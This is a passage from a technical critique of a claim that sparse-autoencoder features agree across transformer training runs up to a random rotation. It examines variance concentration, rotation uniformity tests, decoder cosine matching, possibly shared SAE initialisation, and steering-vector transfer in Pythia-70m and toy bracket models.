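Pythia-70m is a milder case. At a middle layer of a version trained on text without duplicates, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 81.9 per cent. If McCann's runs are similar, the formula gives a minimum for EV<sub>rest</sub>, because EV<sub>first</sub> can't exceed 1:

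| Total EV | Smallest possible EV outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.17 |

McCann's best Pythia scores, from the middle of the model, therefore can't come from the dominant direction alone. Scores nearer 0.9 could occur even if the other directions matched poorly. The bottom row probably doesn't apply to McCann's lowest score, which is from the input site, before any layer could have produced massive activations.

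Delisle and Tan report that the next 64 principal components of Pythia-70m account for about two thirds of the remaining variance. The first 65 of the 512 directions therefore hold about 94 per cent of the total. An SAE that matched only those 65 and returned the mean for the other 447 would score about 0.94.

McCann doesn't report how the variance of the bracket activations is distributed. It could also be concentrated, because the nine tokens and the position vectors together use at most 15 of the 64 dimensions at the start of the stream.

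### Controls for the rotated scores

One control is to fit the rotation on some sequences and score it on others, but McCann describes no such split. For Pythia, McCann trained and evaluated the SAEs on activations from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 vectors. Delisle and Tan trained each SAE on five million activations and tested it on 200,000 tokens of separate text.

How much the missing split matters depends on how independent the tokens are. For two sets of *n* unrelated vectors that vary equally in all *d* directions, the best rotation produces a spurious overall correlation of roughly

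$$0.85\sqrt{d/n}$$

With *d* = 512 and *n* = 65,536, this is about 0.075. Such a fit would score −0.85 at predicting one run's activations from the other's, barely better than the −1 expected without any fitting. On this estimate, overfitting can't explain McCann's results. But tokens from the same sequence have a lot in common. In the worst case, each sequence would supply only one independent vector, giving 256 in total, and a rotation in 512 dimensions can map 256 perpendicular vectors of equal length exactly onto any other such set. The real amount of overfitting must be somewhere between these two cases, so the test should hold out whole sequences, not just individual tokens.

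The next control removes the dominant direction by finding each run's first principal component separately and subtracting it from that run's activations before training the SAE and fitting the rotation. Delisle and Tan already train SAEs this way. It reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction in every model they tested, by 0.9 per cent in Pythia-70m and by up to 33.9 per cent elsewhere, so the control shouldn't put the SAE at a disadvantage. Leaving out the first token of each sequence is simpler but less reliable. It cut the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7 per cent. The next few directions can also carry a lot of variance, so it would be better still to report the EV separately for several groups of directions.

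The noise baseline also needs to go through the rotation. This means generating Gaussian noise with the second run's mean and covariance, applying the rotation fitted to the real activations, and giving the result to the reference SAE. If the SAE scores 0.95 on this noise, 0.98 on the real rotated activations and 0.99 on activations from its own run, then the rotated activations recover three quarters of its own run's advantage over noise, which would be far more informative than the 0.98 alone.

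Firing correlations need a similar baseline, because a rotation that aligns the variance of two runs will make some features fire together even if those features are meaningless. This baseline needs pairs of noise vectors, one for each run, with the same covariance between runs as the real activations. Any correlation above what these pairs produce would reflect structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

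*Features of SAEs are universal* proposes a test for larger models that is much easier to pass. It would count the rotation account as false if, for some pair of models with ten billion or more parameters, rotation failed to increase the EV. Two models that agreed only on their dominant direction would pass. A test that the rotation account could realistically fail would require the rotated activations to have a higher EV than the rotated noise on new text, with the dominant direction removed.

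## Is the rotation between runs uniformly random?

For Pythia-70m, the fitted rotations have roughly the size and eigenvalues expected of uniformly random rotations. But some highly structured rotations would pass the same tests, and a few of McCann's figures don't fit exact uniformity. Uniformity would also be weak evidence about features, because random starting weights make it likely regardless of what the runs learn. Whether one rotation works at every layer matters more, but McCann's experiment doesn't test this.

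### The three tests

McCann compared the 56 Pythia rotations *R* (eight pairs of runs at seven sites) with the uniform distribution in three ways.

One comparison uses the Frobenius distance ‖*R* − *I*‖ between the rotation *R* and the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector unchanged. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *R* − *I*. It averaged 31.99, and the middle 80 per cent of values lay between 31.94 and 32.03. The predicted distance for a uniformly random rotation is √(2*d*), which is 32.00 at width *d* = 512.

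Another test uses eigenvalues. A rotation consists of separate turns in two-dimensional planes, and its eigenvalues give the angles of those turns. McCann pooled 28,672 angles from the 56 rotations and compared them with 5,120 angles from simulated uniform rotations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.0027, with a p-value of 1.000. Each rotation also had a p-value close to 1 when tested alone.

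The last comparison is between *R* and the permutation, or reordering of coordinates, closest to it. Even that permutation was 29.6 away. McCann concludes that the rotations are drawn uniformly at random and, in *Features of SAEs are universal*, asks readers to examine this claim in particular.

### What the distance measures

The squared entries of a matrix *M* add up to tr(*MᵀM*), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since *RᵀR* = *I*,

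$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(R^{\top}R) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R + \mathrm{tr}\,I = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R$$

The distance therefore depends only on the trace, and any rotation with a trace of zero is exactly √(2*d*) from the identity. A cyclic shift, which moves each coordinate one place along and the last one to the front, is not random, but its diagonal is all zeros, so its distance at width 512 is 32.

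Sepehri (2016), in *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups*, notes that the trace of a uniform rotation is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1. At width 512, a change of 1 in the trace changes the distance by only about 0.03, so the narrow range of distances means only that the traces are small. McCann also reports that the average cosine of the eigenvalue angles is 0.0006, matching the simulated uniform prediction to four decimals. This average is the trace divided by 512, so its exact expected value under uniformity is zero. The 5,120 simulated angles amount to only ten matrices, whose average would typically differ from zero by about 0.0006, so the match is a coincidence.

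The trace still gives a rough count of the dimensions that *R* leaves fixed. If *R* fixes *k* dimensions and rotates the others uniformly at random, the fixed dimensions contribute *k* to the trace and the others contribute about zero. The table converts McCann's distances into traces.

| Comparison | Distance from identity | Uniform prediction | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | 31.99 on average | 32.00 | 0.3 |
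| Shared bracket runs, hidden sites | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 | 7 to 20 |
| Independent bracket runs | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 | 1 to 6 |
| Bracket run, two checkpoints, input site | 10.4 | 11.31 | 10 |
| Bracket run, two checkpoints, late sites | 2.9 to 3.0 | 11.31 | 60 |
| Pythia-70m, two checkpoints, one middle site | 16.81 | 32.00 | 371 |

By this count, the shared bracket runs have about 7 to 20 of their 64 dimensions in common without any rotation, and the independent runs have 1 to 6. The count is rough because a direction that turns only partway adds a fraction, and one that flips sign subtracts 1.

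The rotations between the independent bracket runs don't look quite uniform. McCann describes the distances as within 5 per cent of the prediction, but at width 64 a 5 per cent shortfall means a trace of nearly 6, almost six standard deviations from zero. This is most likely because all ten runs add the same fixed position vectors, which use six dimensions.

### Why the p-value is close to 1

The p-value of a KS test assumes that the data points are independent. The eigenvalues of a uniform rotation are not, because the probability density of their angles contains the factor

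$$\prod_{i<j} (\cos\theta_i - \cos\theta_j)^2$$

which is zero whenever two angles coincide. This is called eigenvalue repulsion, and it spaces the eigenvalues much more evenly than independent points. Sepehri illustrates it with about 50 points on a circle. The points, treated as complex numbers, add up to 7.8 if they are independent (apart from coming in mirror-image pairs), 0.78 if they are the eigenvalues of a uniform 51 × 51 rotation, and 0 if they are perfectly even.

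With McCann's sample sizes, two sets of independent angles from the same distribution would typically differ by a KS statistic of about 0.013, five times the observed 0.0027. If the angles were independent, the probability of a gap that small would be less than one in a trillion. The p-value of 1.000 therefore shows that the independence assumption is wrong. Testing each matrix alone doesn't fix this, because the angles within each matrix repel each other.

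A cyclic shift would also get a p-value near 1, since its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. To calibrate the test, one could calculate the KS statistic for many simulated uniform rotations and see whether McCann's values are typical of them. Theus and colleagues also found roughly uniform eigenvalue angles in a rotation fitted to weights instead of activations. That supports McCann's finding but has the same limitation.

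The eigenvalues of a rotation *R* also don't determine the orientation of the planes in which it turns, because *VRVᵀ* has the same eigenvalues as *R* for any rotation *V*. Uniform randomness is a claim about how rotations vary from pair to pair, but all eight Pythia pairs could have exactly the same rotation and still pass the eigenvalue test.

Sepehri found this problem in a fast method for generating random rotations. After one step, the method's output in 51 dimensions passed the eigenvalue tests, but a test that compares the whole matrices in a sample with one another rejected uniformity (p ≈ 10⁻⁴²). The equivalent for Pythia would be to check that the eight rotations at each site are unrelated to one another. Eight rotations can't establish uniformity in general when each has 130,816 free angles, but they can rule out specific alternatives.

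### How close is the nearest permutation?

One specific alternative is that Adam ties some features to the coordinate axes. The search for a nearby permutation is the most relevant of McCann's tests here, because a few matching coordinates would bring *R* closer to a permutation. For a permutation *P*,

$$\lVert R-P\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(P^{\top}R)$$

and tr(*PᵀR*) is the sum of 512 entries of *R*, one from each row and each column. McCann's distance of 29.6 corresponds to a sum of about 74.

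In a uniformly random rotation of this width, the largest entry in a row averages about 0.135. Even if a permutation could pick the largest entry in every row, the sum would be only 69 and the distance 29.8. McCann's permutation is therefore closer than a uniform rotation should allow. Allowing sign flips would lower the limit to 29.6, but a real search would not reach it because some rows have their largest entries in the same column.

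McCann attributes the closeness to the search, which would find a somewhat better match than the identity in any random matrix, but gives no figure for uniform rotations. The result may instead reflect slight agreement between the axes of different runs. Running the same search on simulated rotations and listing the largest entries of *R* would settle this.

### Directions that the fit can't determine

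The software returns an arbitrary rotation in directions where the activations don't vary, and noise can determine the rotation where they vary only slightly. But the distance from the identity and the eigenvalue test give these directions as much weight as any others.

The fitted rotation can be far from the identity even when the activations have hardly moved. In McCann's comparison of two checkpoints from bracket seed 0, the fitted rotation at the input site is 10.4 from the identity, not far below the 11.31 expected of a uniform rotation. Yet the SAE transfers between the checkpoints with an EV of at least 0.90 before any rotation.

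The activations at this site use at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, so the software chooses the rotation arbitrarily in at least 49. The trace of about 10 is roughly what one would expect if most of the directions in use stayed in place and the rest were arbitrary. McCann infers that the drift is concentrated at the input and that the shared output matrices dampen it later in the network. But seed 0 trained its own output matrices, so they were not held fixed between these checkpoints. The distances at later sites are probably smaller because the activations there vary in more directions, which leaves less of the rotation undetermined.

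A better measure would be how far the rotation moves the actual activations *X*, after subtracting their mean:

$$\frac{\lVert XR-X\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2} = 2 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}XR)}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

This is zero if the activations stay put, and averages 2 for uniform rotations. Directions without variance don't affect it.

The same problem could affect the Pythia results. If McCann's runs resemble the Pythia model that Delisle and Tan measured, the distance and the eigenvalues mostly reflect 447 of the 512 directions, which together account for only about 6 per cent of the variance.

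In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found that the error left by fitted rotations lay mostly outside the directions in which the target model's activations varied most. They compared language models that had each been trained on a single language, fitting a separate rotation at each layer to about 4,000 translated sentence pairs. At the last layer, the rotated vector for a new sentence was closest to its own translation 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without a rotation. An unrestricted linear map reduced the squared error by a further 36 per cent, so these models differed by more than a rotation. The models also differed in language, which makes them a harder case than two seeds of the same model.

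In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) directly tested whether undetermined directions matter. They trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits and continued until the activations for each digit had contracted towards a single point. The last hidden layer was 512 wide, but the activations used only 45 to 50 dimensions in the three networks they examined most closely. A Procrustes fit between two of these networks therefore leaves at least 462 dimensions undetermined, which account for about 81 per cent of the rotation's angles.

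Truong and Phan kept each fitted rotation fixed on the dimensions in use and repeatedly drew the rest, which the fit doesn't determine, at random. They used each version to apply one network's output layer to another network's activations. The scores for new images were the same to four decimal places in every version, but they differed by about 13 per cent from those of the network that supplied the activations. The undetermined dimensions couldn't explain this error, so the networks must have differed in the dimensions they did use.

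One could run the same test on Pythia by redrawing the rotation in directions with little variance. If the SAE's score barely changed, the apparent randomness of *R* in those directions would not be evidence about how the runs represent text, and the uniformity tests should use only the part of the rotation that the data determine.

### Half the distance is not half the rotation group

In McCann's comparison of an early and a final Pythia checkpoint, the rotation that raised the SAE's EV from −0.86 to 0.73 was 16.81 from the identity. Because this is about half of 32, McCann concludes that drift within a run accounts for about half the volume of the rotation group, the set of all rotations.

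The drift stays in a tiny part of the rotation group. Nearly all the group's volume lies at a distance of about 32 from the identity, and although 16.81 is about half that distance, fewer than one uniform rotation in 10<sup>29,000</sup> is that close. A distance of 16.81 corresponds to a trace of 371, while the trace of a uniform rotation has a standard deviation of about 1.

Different kinds of drift could also produce the same distance. Turning every plane by about 44 degrees would give 16.81, and so would leaving 371 dimensions unchanged and randomly rotating the other 141. Some of the distance could again come from directions with little variance. *Features of SAEs are universal* calls this comparison the "most dubious part of the experiment".

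### Does one rotation work at every layer?

A symmetry of the residual stream applies the same rotation at every layer, but McCann fits a separate one at each site. For each pair of Pythia runs, that gives seven rotations with about 916,000 angles in total, compared with 131,000 for a single rotation. Seven unrelated rotations could therefore score well at every site without being a symmetry of the transformer.

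A rotation that fits one set of vectors well is also weak evidence that two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) considers someone who rotates a copied model's weights to hide where it came from. The paper tries to undo this by fitting a rotation between weight matrices, but finds that the method also aligns unrelated models.

Merging models raises the question of whether all layers can share one map. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) points out that requiring one permutation for all layers makes a good match harder to find. It considers both fitting one permutation to the features of all layers together and fitting a separate permutation for each layer.

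The best evidence for a single rotation comes from Li and Shen, who aligned the weights of pairs of Pythia models with one rotation of the whole stream, along with changes inside the layers. The loss barrier fell from 9.89 to 0.86 at 14 million parameters, from 4.99 to 0.37 at 410 million, and from 4.60 to 0.23 at one billion. A single rotation can make weights compatible enough to blend fairly well. But Li and Shen chose the rotation to make the weights compatible and did not test whether it matches the models' activations at each site.

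In McCann's shared cohort, the input site needs no rotation, while the hidden sites need a large one. A single symmetry could still explain both if it left the input directions alone and rotated only the others. One could test this by applying a rotation fitted at a hidden site to the input activations. It should leave them unchanged, so seed 0's SAE should reconstruct them as well as before. If the reconstruction score fell sharply, the fitted rotation couldn't be a symmetry that leaves the frozen embedding in place.

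For the independent bracket runs and Pythia, the test is to fit a rotation at one site and apply it at all the others, using new sequences. It should score nearly as well at each site as that site's own rotation. Neighbouring sites will agree to some extent because the stream carries most of its content from one to the next, so a stricter test would fit the rotation to what one block adds to the stream and apply it to what a distant block adds. If the rotation failed there, the runs could still have similar geometry at each site, but they would not be rotated copies of the same network.

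## Can learned feature directions match while activations do not?

If the activations of two runs differ by a random rotation, the directions that SAEs learn from them should differ by the same rotation and match only by chance. McCann nevertheless reports that almost all the directions match closely with no rotation. This is most likely because the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved little during training. That explanation is an inference, because McCann doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised or how many steps they trained for.

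### Matching directions by cosine

To compare two SAEs, one takes each decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>* from one of them and finds the direction *d′<sub>j</sub>* in the other with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones):

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

McCann trained a separate SAE on each run at each site and compared their decoders in this way.

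| | Average best match | Features with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bracket runs, late sites | 0.89 | at least 98 per cent |
| Pythia-70m, intermediate sites | 0.91 to 0.93 | at least 99 per cent |
| Pythia-70m, last site | not reported | 62 per cent |

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since it allows angles of up to 60 degrees. The averages show a much closer match. A cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, which is very small in a space with 512 dimensions.

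These same runs fail the transfer test, in which one run's SAE has to reconstruct another run's activations. McCann reconciles the two results by proposing that the decoders are aligned while the encoders read from a rotated frame. On this view, transfer fails because of the encoders, which decoder cosine does not measure.

### The decoder has to rotate too

An SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, because the decoder's output has to land on the activation that the encoder received. Suppose an SAE with encoder matrix *W* and decoder matrix *D* works well on run A, and run B's activations are run A's multiplied by a rotation *R*. With activations as rows and the biases left out, the matching SAE for run B has the encoder *RᵀW* and the decoder *DR*:

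$$\sigma\big((xR)(R^{\top}W)\big)\,DR = \sigma(xW)\,DR = \hat{x}R$$

The same features fire with the same strengths, and the reconstruction is the original one rotated by *R*. The reconstruction error is unchanged, so this SAE works exactly as well on run B as the original did on run A. Every decoder direction *d* has become *dR*.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, run A stored depth along (1, 0) and run B stored it along (0, 1). If SAEs found the depth feature in both runs, their decoder directions for it would be these two vectors, which have a cosine of 0. Comparing decoder directions would therefore not match the two, even though they represent the same feature.

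If the rotation between Pythia runs is as random as McCann concludes, SAE features that match across runs should have different decoder directions in each run. Rotating the directions before comparing them would remove the conflict, but McCann doesn't describe doing this.

Two SAE decoders can stay the same while the activations rotate. An SAE has many more directions than the stream has dimensions, so one fixed set of directions can rebuild activations in any orientation if the encoder combines them differently. But the directions would then carry no information about either run, and a high cosine between the two decoders' directions wouldn't be evidence of shared features.

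### How well do unrelated directions match?

Some similarity arises by chance, because each direction has hundreds or thousands of candidates to match. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, the probability of a cosine of at least *t* is no more than e<sup>−*dt*²/2</sup>. Korznikov and colleagues use this bound to show that a random decoder is very unlikely to contain any particular feature. With *n* candidates, the expected number of matches above *t* is at most *n* times as large. Setting that to 1 gives an estimate of the best match that chance would produce:

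$$n\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

This estimate is about 0.44 for 512 features in 64 dimensions and about 0.18 for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions. Both are slightly too high, and the true averages are nearer 0.37 and 0.16. The larger bracket SAE, with 2,048 features, would raise the estimate in 64 dimensions only to 0.49.

McCann's averages are far above these chance levels. By the same formula, an SAE at width 64 would need about 100 billion directions to produce a match of 0.89 by chance. At width 512, it would need about 10<sup>92</sup> directions to produce a match of 0.91.

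In the bracket model, the frozen output matrices could account for part of the excess. The fitted rotations suggest that the shared runs have at most about 20 of their 64 dimensions in common. A typical direction has about 20/64 of its squared length in those dimensions, so its cosine with its own rotated copy would be around 0.31. Features that lie mostly in the common dimensions would match better, but it would be surprising if nearly all features lay there. Pythia's runs share no matrices, yet their directions match even better.

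Rotation also doesn't easily explain the drop at Pythia's last site. McCann attributes the drop to the unembedding, which each run learns separately and which reads from the stream in its own way. But the fitted rotations look just as random at the other sites. If a random rotation lowers the share of matching features to 62 per cent at the last site, it should lower the share as much at the others. In fact, a random rotation should bring the share close to zero at every site.

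### SAEs trained twice on the same model

Decoder cosine makes more sense for two SAEs trained on the same model, since they are trained on the same activations and there is no rotation between them. Yet even these SAEs often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their random initial weights.

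Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. On one layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of features were shared for SAEs with about 32,000 features, compared with 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

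Delisle and Tan used a looser test, in which a feature passes if its nearest decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In their ten language models, 44 to 68 per cent of features passed.

| Comparison | Type of SAE | Test | Features that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with itself | TopK | same partner, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 30 per cent |
| Pythia-160M with itself | TopK | same partner, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 42 per cent |
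| Ten models, each with itself | TopK | decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 44 to 68 per cent |
| Different Pythia-70m runs, intermediate sites | ReLU | decoder cosine above 0.5 | at least 99 per cent |

The rows aren't directly comparable, so the bottom one doesn't show that SAEs agree better across different models than on a single one. McCann's threshold is lower, and the type of SAE also affects agreement a great deal. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. McCann's use a ReLU and a penalty on the total strength of the active features (an L1 penalty), which makes their features more reproducible. Among the 50 features with the largest effect on each model's predictions, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 95 to 100 per cent across seeds, while TopK SAEs shared between 5.5 and 90 per cent, depending on the model.

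The amount of training also differs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on 8 billion tokens, while McCann trained the Pythia SAEs on 65,536 activations. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap and that adding features reduced it.

A reproducible type of SAE could therefore reach a very high score on a single model, but not across randomly rotated activations, because the more reliably an SAE finds the directions the data favour, the more closely its decoder has to follow the rotation.

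### Did the SAEs start from the same directions?

Programs often reset the random seed before each training run to make results reproducible. If McCann's code did this for the SAEs, they would all have started with identical decoders. Their average best match before training would then have been exactly 1, even between SAEs to be trained on different transformers.

How much of this would survive depends on how far the directions move. Suppose a direction ends training with a cosine of *c* to its starting point in both SAEs, and the two movements are unrelated. The components along the starting direction contribute *c*² to the cosine between the final directions, and the other components contribute about zero, so the expected match is *c*². An average match of 0.91 to 0.93 would require *c* to be about 0.96, a turn of only 15 to 18 degrees.

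An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even if its decoder moves this little. Korznikov and colleagues varied how far each decoder direction could move from its random start, with these results on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google:

| Lowest cosine allowed with the starting direction | Expected match between two such SAEs at the limit | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
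| 1 (decoder frozen) | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| no limit | | 0.85 |

The middle column applies the *c*² rule and is not a measurement. Every value in it is above McCann's threshold of 0.5.

Unrestricted SAEs can also stay near their starting directions early in training. Korznikov and colleagues tracked an SAE whose final explained variance was 0.86. After 5 per cent of training, it had reached 0.80, and most of its decoder directions had barely changed. After 10 per cent, it had reached 0.82, and cosines to the starting directions still clustered around 0.8. The researchers suggest that much of an SAE's reconstruction comes from learning how to combine nearly random directions.

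McCann's SAEs may well have had little training. The reproduction instructions allow about three hours on one consumer graphics card for all the Pythia SAEs. Comparing every pair of nine runs at seven sites takes 63 SAEs, so each gets about three minutes. That is short, but a small SAE can take thousands of steps in that time, so it doesn't prove the SAEs were undertrained.

This kind of mistake has a precedent. One study matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and concluded that the study's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

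A shared starting point for the decoder directions would explain all the main observations. The directions would match between runs whose activations don't, and they would match about equally well at most sites. The weaker match at Pythia's last site would mean that the directions moved further from their starting point there, perhaps because the activations differ in size or shape. McCann's paper doesn't confirm this explanation for the weaker match.

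### Controls for a common start

The quickest way to check whether the SAEs started from the same weights is to see whether matching features have the same number, which needs no new training. If they did, feature 17 in one SAE will usually match feature 17 in another. For unrelated SAEs with 4,096 features, a feature's best match would have the same number only about once in 4,096 cases. Comparing each trained direction with its own starting direction would also help, as would running the whole decoder comparison on the untrained SAEs. If the untrained decoders match at 1 and the trained ones at 0.92, training has reduced the agreement instead of creating it.

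The full control is to retrain the SAEs with a different, recorded seed for each. The rotation account makes clear predictions for the Pythia runs:

| Comparison with new SAE seeds | Predicted average best match |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs on the same run | the highest level one can expect |
| SAEs on different runs, no rotation | chance, at most about 0.18 |
| SAEs on different runs, after rotating one decoder | close to the level for the same run |

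Comparing the directions after rotation would test the rotation account more strictly than McCann's reconstruction scores do, because two SAEs with independent random starts can't both learn the same few thousand directions by accident. If the average stayed near chance even after the rotation, while two SAEs on one run agreed well, the runs would probably have different features.

Tracking the match during SAE training would also be informative. With separate starts, the match should begin at chance and rise as the SAEs find directions that the data favour, whereas with a common start it should begin at 1 and fall.

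If the average across runs stayed near 0.9 with separate starts and no rotation, the inference about a common start would be wrong. That result would also cast serious doubt on the claim that the runs have randomly rotated activations, because it would mean that the data lead both runs to the same directions.

### What earlier studies compared

McCann presents decoder cosine as the standard evidence that different models learn the same features. Of the four works McCann cites as relying on it, two clearly use other methods.

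Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They state that comparing features across models requires a description that doesn't depend on the model, and they use two. One is how strongly a feature fires on each of a fixed set of tokens. The other is how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. For each feature in one model, they found the feature in the other whose firing correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. (These figures aren't comparable with McCann's lower firing correlations, since Bricken and colleagues chose the best of 4,096 candidates, while McCann followed a single feature from one run to another.)

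Bricken and colleagues compare decoder directions only among SAEs trained on the same transformer, to show how a broad feature splits into narrower ones when the SAE gets larger. They also found that features can fire together without having similar effects on the token scores. Two features that fire on abbreviated journal names in citations had a firing correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and their effects on the other tokens were mostly noise.

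Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m. The models' residual streams have 512 and 768 dimensions, so the cosine between a decoder direction from one and a decoder direction from the other is undefined. Lan and colleagues paired features by how similarly they fire, then compared the two sets of paired decoder directions with measures that rotation doesn't affect. They chose these measures because each model develops its own basis, which is the problem that McCann says the field overlooks.

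One of the measures, SVCCA, finds the main directions of variation in each set and tests how well they correlate across the pairs. For middle layers of the two Pythia models, features related to six concepts, such as emotions and countries, scored between 0.50 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 when the same features were paired at random. This is good evidence that the selected features share geometry, but Lan and colleagues had already removed features that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces and padding, along with pairs with no top token in common. They report that this filtering raised the scores considerably.

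The other two works are *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) and the paper that introduced Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Lan and colleagues, who cite both, describe *Scaling Monosemanticity* as mapping the features of a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They say they know of only one earlier study, by Bricken and colleagues, that quantitatively compared individual SAE features between models. This suggests that neither *Scaling Monosemanticity* nor the Gemma Scope paper used decoder cosine as evidence of agreement between models.

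McCann is right that decoder cosine can't show whether an SAE will work on another model, but the proposed replacement keeps it as one of three measures. *Features of SAEs are universal* calls a high decoder cosine "necessary but not sufficient" for shared features. It isn't necessary if the two models' coordinate frames are rotated relative to each other, because two runs with exactly the same features would then score at chance until someone rotated one decoder to match the other.

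## Do steering vectors carry over from one run to another?

Without adjustment for the change of coordinates, steering vectors carry over only partly between the shared bracket runs, and apparently not at all between Pythia runs. McCann describes the effect in Pythia as inverted, but this can't be determined from the measurements, and a random rotation would be expected to make the effect unrelated, not opposite. If the runs differ by a rotation, rotating the vectors first should let them carry over. McCann recommends this but reports no test of it. The available evidence comes from pairs of different models, where fitted maps transfer some steering vectors almost intact and others not at all.

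### A difference of two means

To build a steering vector, researchers record a model's activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as positive and negative sentences, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

They then add α*v* to the stream at the same site while the model runs, where α is the dose.

In the earlier two-dimensional picture, run A stores depth along the first axis and the rule-breaking flag along the second. If its activations average (2, 0) on valid strings and (2, 1) on broken ones, the steering vector is the difference, (0, 1), and adding it switches the flag on. Run B stores the same content after a quarter turn, so its depth lies along (0, 1) and its flag along (−1, 0). Adding run A's vector to run B therefore raises the depth by 1 and leaves the flag unchanged. Rotating the vector by the same quarter turn gives (−1, 0), which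 switches on run B's flag.

### Three vectors in the shared bracket runs

McCann built three steering vectors from seed 0 and added them unchanged to seeds 1 to 4, which share seed 0's input and output matrices. McCann added the vectors between the attention layer and the MLP in the second block, so only the MLP remains before the output.

| Vector | Effect in the other runs | Shared matrix that reads the direction |
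|---|---|---|
| Shift the depth | 1.02 times the effect in seed 0, at α = 2 | depth output matrix |
| Suppress the invalidity signal | needs about four times the dose | validity output matrix, in part |
| Change the closing-bracket signal | accuracy falls by 0.183 at α = 0.5, where seed 0 shows no effect | little or none, according to McCann |

The skip connection explains the depth result. If *x* is the stream at this site, the final stream after steering is

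$$x + \alpha v + \text{MLP}\big(N(x + \alpha v)\big)$$

The middle term reaches the depth output matrix *U* directly and, before normalisation, adds α*vU* to the scores. Since all five runs have the same *U*, this contribution is the same in each, even if the runs differ internally. The successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that the runs represent depth similarly inside. A vector built from the columns of *U*, with no recorded activations, might transfer just as well.

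The invalidity signal depends more on the last MLP. The attention layer has already computed what fraction of the positions so far broke a rule, and the MLP sets the flag if that fraction is above zero. Each run's MLP learned to read its input along its own directions, so seed 0's vector only partly matches the directions used in another run. If the effect were proportional to the dose, needing four times the dose would mean that about a quarter of the effect carries over.

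McCann explains the closing-bracket vector by suggesting that it lies mostly in directions the interior can rotate. This is plausible but incomplete. The frozen embedding adds the same signal for each bracket to the stream in every run, and the skip connections carry it to this site, so a vector that contrasts closing brackets with other tokens should have some part in common across runs. McCann could test the explanation by measuring how much of each vector's squared length lies in the frozen directions. If these span *k* of the 64 dimensions, a random vector's share would be about *k*/64. If McCann is right, the closing-bracket vector's share should be lower than that and the depth vector's much higher.

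The experiment also lacks a control with random vectors of the same length, so the 0.183 drop could be what any vector of that length would cause.

### Pythia and the label "inverted"

For Pythia-70m, McCann built vectors for sentiment, preference between names, and large versus small numbers, using 20 sentences on each side of each contrast. McCann took the vectors from a middle layer of seed 1 and added them unchanged to other runs. At every dose, the effect was 1.8 to 10.0 times as large in the other runs as in seed 1. McCann calls this the inverted regime and attributes it to the lack of any shared matrix. *Features of SAEs are universal* goes further, describing the closing-bracket vector as steering "the opposite way" in other runs.

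The bracket figures don't show a reversal. At α = 0.5 the vector has no effect in seed 0, so there is nothing for the other runs to reverse. At α = 1 the effect in the other runs is 8.43 times the effect in seed 0. A reversal would make this ratio negative, unless McCann compared only the sizes of the effects. The vector's intended direction is also unclear, because the paper describes it as amplifying the closing-bracket signal and the post describes it as suppressing that signal.

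On Pythia, McCann measured the effect as a KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show the direction of a change. For a small dose, the divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, v F v^{\top}$$

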